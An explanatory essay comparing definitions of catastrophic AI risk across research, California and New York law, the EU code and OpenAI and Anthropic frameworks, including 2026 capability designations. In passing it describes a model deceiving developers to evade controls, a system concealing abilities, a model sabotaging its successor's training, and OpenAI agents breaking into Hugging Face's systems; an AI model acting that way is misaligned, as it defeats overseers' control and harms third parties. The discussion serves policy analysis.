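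Critch told people worried about extinction not to get angry with those who work on smaller harms. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that asking why computer scientists are discussing unfair loans instead of extinction only slows the field's progress towards admitting that its work can do damage. For decades, researchers had described only the benefits of their work when they asked for public money. He thought that everyone who wanted to change this habit should work together, and he welcomed a new rule requiring authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to describe the possible negative effects of their research.

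Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the critics' argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

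This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction must displace other fears. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because reading a few headlines is a brief experience. It also doesn't show what happens to funding or policy, because money a government spends on one risk can't be spent on another.

Funding for present harms could fall even if public concern about them didn't. Suppose a funder divides $12 million in proportion to public concern, which stands at 80 points for present harms and 40 for extinction. Present harms receive $8 million. If concern about extinction rises to 50 points and nothing else changes, they receive about $7.4 million. But greater concern about AI in general might persuade the funder to increase the total, and then both causes could gain. We can't tell from a survey of attitudes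 which of these happens.

In *AI safety for everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh systematically reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, including making them resistant to deliberate attacks and understanding how models reach their results. They object to treating AI safety as only about existential risk, because doing so may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who doubt the existential danger to oppose safety measures in general.

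Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want to keep "AI safety" broad, and Critch wanted a separate name for existential safety, so they largely agree on terminology. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is also evidence that concern about extinction does not dominate published safety research.

A review of published papers is weaker evidence about researchers' motives. Critch and Krueger noted in 2020 that much thinking about existential risk from AI was informal, and that researchers tended to explain relevant work by its smaller, more concrete uses. Critch's example in the interview was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 research agenda that makes sense even to a reader who thinks existential risk is ridiculous. A review could easily count such work as research on everyday safety even if its authors were worried about extinction.

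For someone harmed by a biased program, the researcher's motive matters less than whether the research helps. The critics' main complaint is about power and resources. Testing it would require tracking grants, parliamentary hearings and new laws over several years. The critics would have a much stronger case if support for work on present harms fell as talk of extinction increased, and fell further where there was more of that talk.

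## Catastrophe thresholds in law and company policy

A regulator could hardly enforce a rule against outcomes "comparable to extinction", because people with different theories of value would disagree about which outcomes it covered. Legislators and AI companies have therefore written rules about deaths, financial losses and what a model can do. The companies started first, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes their safety frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the two state laws apply "catastrophic" to much smaller harms than the companies usually have in mind.

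### The definitions

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several things. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises these as helping someone to create or release weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to the Assembly's analysis of that draft.

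According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, a frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "large" developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. Some duties apply only to large developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

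The EU's rules instead concern "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on safety and security for companies that sign it. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company then judges how likely and severe each risk is, and whether it is acceptable.

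OpenAI's policy sets a higher bar than the state laws. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company's first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, defined catastrophic risk as similar economic losses or harm to "many individuals", and explicitly included existential risk in that definition.

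Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and sets no numerical threshold. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

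| Rules | Harm named | Deaths or dollars | Must the harm be irreversible? | What makes a rule apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | No | Computing power, and for some duties company revenue |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No fixed number | No | Computing power and capability |
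| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Only if it is not felt immediately | Capability |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risk | No fixed number | Not in general, but one threshold concerns irreversibly higher odds of catastrophe | Capability, and how people use the model |

The world's population of 8 billion is 160 million times the states' threshold of 50 people, and 4 million times OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" if we read that as 2,000. The Center for AI Safety's *About AI Risk* reserves "catastrophic" for risks to human wellbeing on a global scale, much as the older literature does with "global catastrophic risk", so an explosion that killed 60 people would fall far short of its standard. Under the state laws, $1 billion of damage is enough even if nobody dies.

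Companies therefore have to work with two definitions of catastrophic risk at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses the SB 53 definition in separate documents. When either company calls a catastrophic risk low, the meaning depends on which document the statement comes from.

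### Why the rules use smaller harms

A fixed number sets how bad the harm must be, so after an accident an investigator can count the dead without first deciding whether future generations matter as much as present ones. But the laws also cover risks, so a company still has to judge whether a disaster is foreseeable and whether its model would contribute materially, and two honest experts could disagree about both.

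A low threshold also lets governments act before the worst happens, since nobody could enforce a law against human extinction after a violation. New York sets an even lower threshold for reporting. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the incidents that developers must report include cases where losing control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

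If dangerous systems usually cause small accidents first, reports of those accidents could be very valuable. Suppose a flaw causes 100 minor incidents for every disaster. A regulator who heard about half of the incidents would probably have plenty of warning. But a system that concealed its abilities until nobody could stop it might cause no minor incidents, so the absence of reports would be falsely reassuring.

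Laws that cover smaller harms also attract wider support. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists a large service workers' union, a technology watchdog and a state oversight commission among the supporters of SB 53, alongside groups worried that AI could go rogue. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction can still want companies to take precautions against a chemical attack. Critch and Krueger also wanted broad agreement when they restricted ARCHES to extinction, but they only needed researchers to agree on a goal. A legislature also has to agree that the danger is real enough to justify a law.

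The legal category is broad enough to include both bad outcomes and much worse ones, so companies and regulators have to distinguish between them on their own. Under SB 53, a model with a 1% chance of helping to kill 60 people and a model with a 1% chance of helping to kill everyone could both pose a "catastrophic risk."

### Harms without a single incident

The most important gap in the state laws is that the harm must come from a single incident. Accumulative risks are by definition spread over many events. If AI systems contributed to 1,000 separate accidents that each killed 40 people, 40,000 people would die, but no accident would reach the threshold. The laws could also miss the production web, in which competing automated companies slowly use up the air and water. By the time one event killed more than 50 people, it might be too late to stop the process. Gradual disempowerment could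 go on for decades without killing anybody.

SB 53 also covers fewer kinds of AI than Critch's definition does. A program that only designed viruses might need a thousandth of the computing power required to count as a frontier model, so the law would not apply to it however dangerous it was. Goodwin adds that the law's definition leaves out risks from lawful activity by the federal government. This exclusion is understandable in a state law, but a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove might well legalize its actions first.

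OpenAI's framework can miss slow harms in another way. The company closely tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm
- tests can measure the capability
- the harm would be severe
- people could not have caused it in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be felt immediately, or nobody could feasibly put it right

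A permanent loss of human influence could satisfy the last of these, because irreversible harm need not be sudden. But it would be harder to measure. It is fairly easy to test whether a model can break into a computer, but no test of one model can show whether voters will still have influence in 50 years.

Persuasion is one risk that fell outside the criteria. OpenAI's first framework tracked it, but the 2025 version doesn't. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He accepted that much of the response has to come from society, but did not think this excused the company from tracking the capability. The old Critical level covered content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own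 interests, and such content could clearly help a would-be dictator.

Harmful manipulation is one of the EU code's four compulsory risks, so OpenAI has returned to the subject in the document it wrote for regulators. It calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. The code's broad list suits slow harms better than a death-toll threshold does. Its weakness is that the company decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the phrase "the well-being of society" gives it a lot of discretion.

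Anthropic comes closest to the philosophers' idea of a catastrophe that nobody notices at the time. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For instance, a model might tamper with the training of its successor. Nobody would be hurt at the time, and an investigator might find no damage, but humanity's prospects would be worse. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which measures a loss of expected value, treats such an event similarly.

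### Human-level intelligence in the rules

All of these rules can apply to AI that does not match people across most or all tasks. The state laws use the amount of computing power that went into training a model, rather than how capable the model is. The EU's AI Act compares models with other models. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the lead drafters of the code's safety chapter explained that systemic risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and the drafters expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

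The companies compare models with people, but usually in one kind of work. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would be enough to meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A system could pass either test and still lack other human abilities, such as cooking or comforting a child. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control comes closest to a general human-level condition. It describes a model superior to the most expert humans in most complex projects. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and they rank degrees of risk within a policy that already applies to weaker models.

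Critch left human-level intelligence out because he was defining a class of outcomes, and a weaker machine might bring them about. Regulators and companies leave it out for a more practical reason, which is that they need something they can measure before a model is released. They can count operations or test hacking ability without settling the dispute about AGI. Anthropic says it concentrates on AI research partly because progress there is easier to assess than in fields such as energy or robotics. The need for measurement justifies choosing convenient thresholds, but systems below them may still be unsafe.

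### What "Critical" means for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has two main capability levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, OpenAI's first at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

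Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with a Critical cybersecurity capability could lead to catastrophe if someone used it to hack military or industrial systems. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if nobody ever misuses the model.

Astra's designation is much less informative about extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers get past the safeguards, a 10% chance that they then kill thousands of people, and a 0.1% chance that such an attack causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The existential risk by this route is 1 in 100,000. If the last probability were 10%, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, but Astra would have the same designation. Nobody knows the right probabilities, and they depend on power stations, armies and governments at least as much as on the model.

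A company can also decide that a model is too dangerous to release for reasons other than its capability level. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described stricter demands for evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training, and said the company had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The danger depends partly on how a model tends to behave and how well people contain it, which a measure of hacking skill doesn't cover.

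### Claude Opus 5.5 and the pace of research

Anthropic's ratings show the same gap between a threshold and a risk. Its policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The company considers this threshold met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, so two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

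Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the model's system card, which sets out its test results and risks, gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If this refers to the overall rate of progress, the yearly gain in Anthropic's example would be at least 9¹·⁵, or 27 times. The true figure could be higher, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic had already reached the threshold. Nor does it measure how likely the model was to cause a disaster.

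In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

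Outsiders can't easily check such a judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Zvi's summary, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which spans the threshold.

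Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated 9 November and said that the model had probably not met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

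Faster research could still matter a great deal for existential risk. OpenAI warns in its framework that new capabilities might emerge faster than people can identify and control the dangers. But how much a doubling adds to the risk depends on what the new systems can do and whether safety work also speeds up, and the threshold doesn't measure either of these.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

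In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI researchers and company leaders signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Protos, *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*).

The statement names extinction, which the state laws leave out, but it sets no threshold. It doesn't specify a probability, a dangerous capability or anything a company must do, so a signatory could release a new model the next day without breaking a promise. This made it easy to sign, since people didn't have to agree on how likely extinction was or say what they would give up to prevent it.

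Even a signatory who gives a probability may not make clear what outcome it refers to. Protos reports that in September 2025 Amodei put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 25%. Under SB 53's definition of catastrophe, that would mean a 75% chance that no AI incident ever kills or injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, which would be a rather hopeful forecast. The same figure would mean a 25% chance that everyone dies if "catastrophe" meant extinction.
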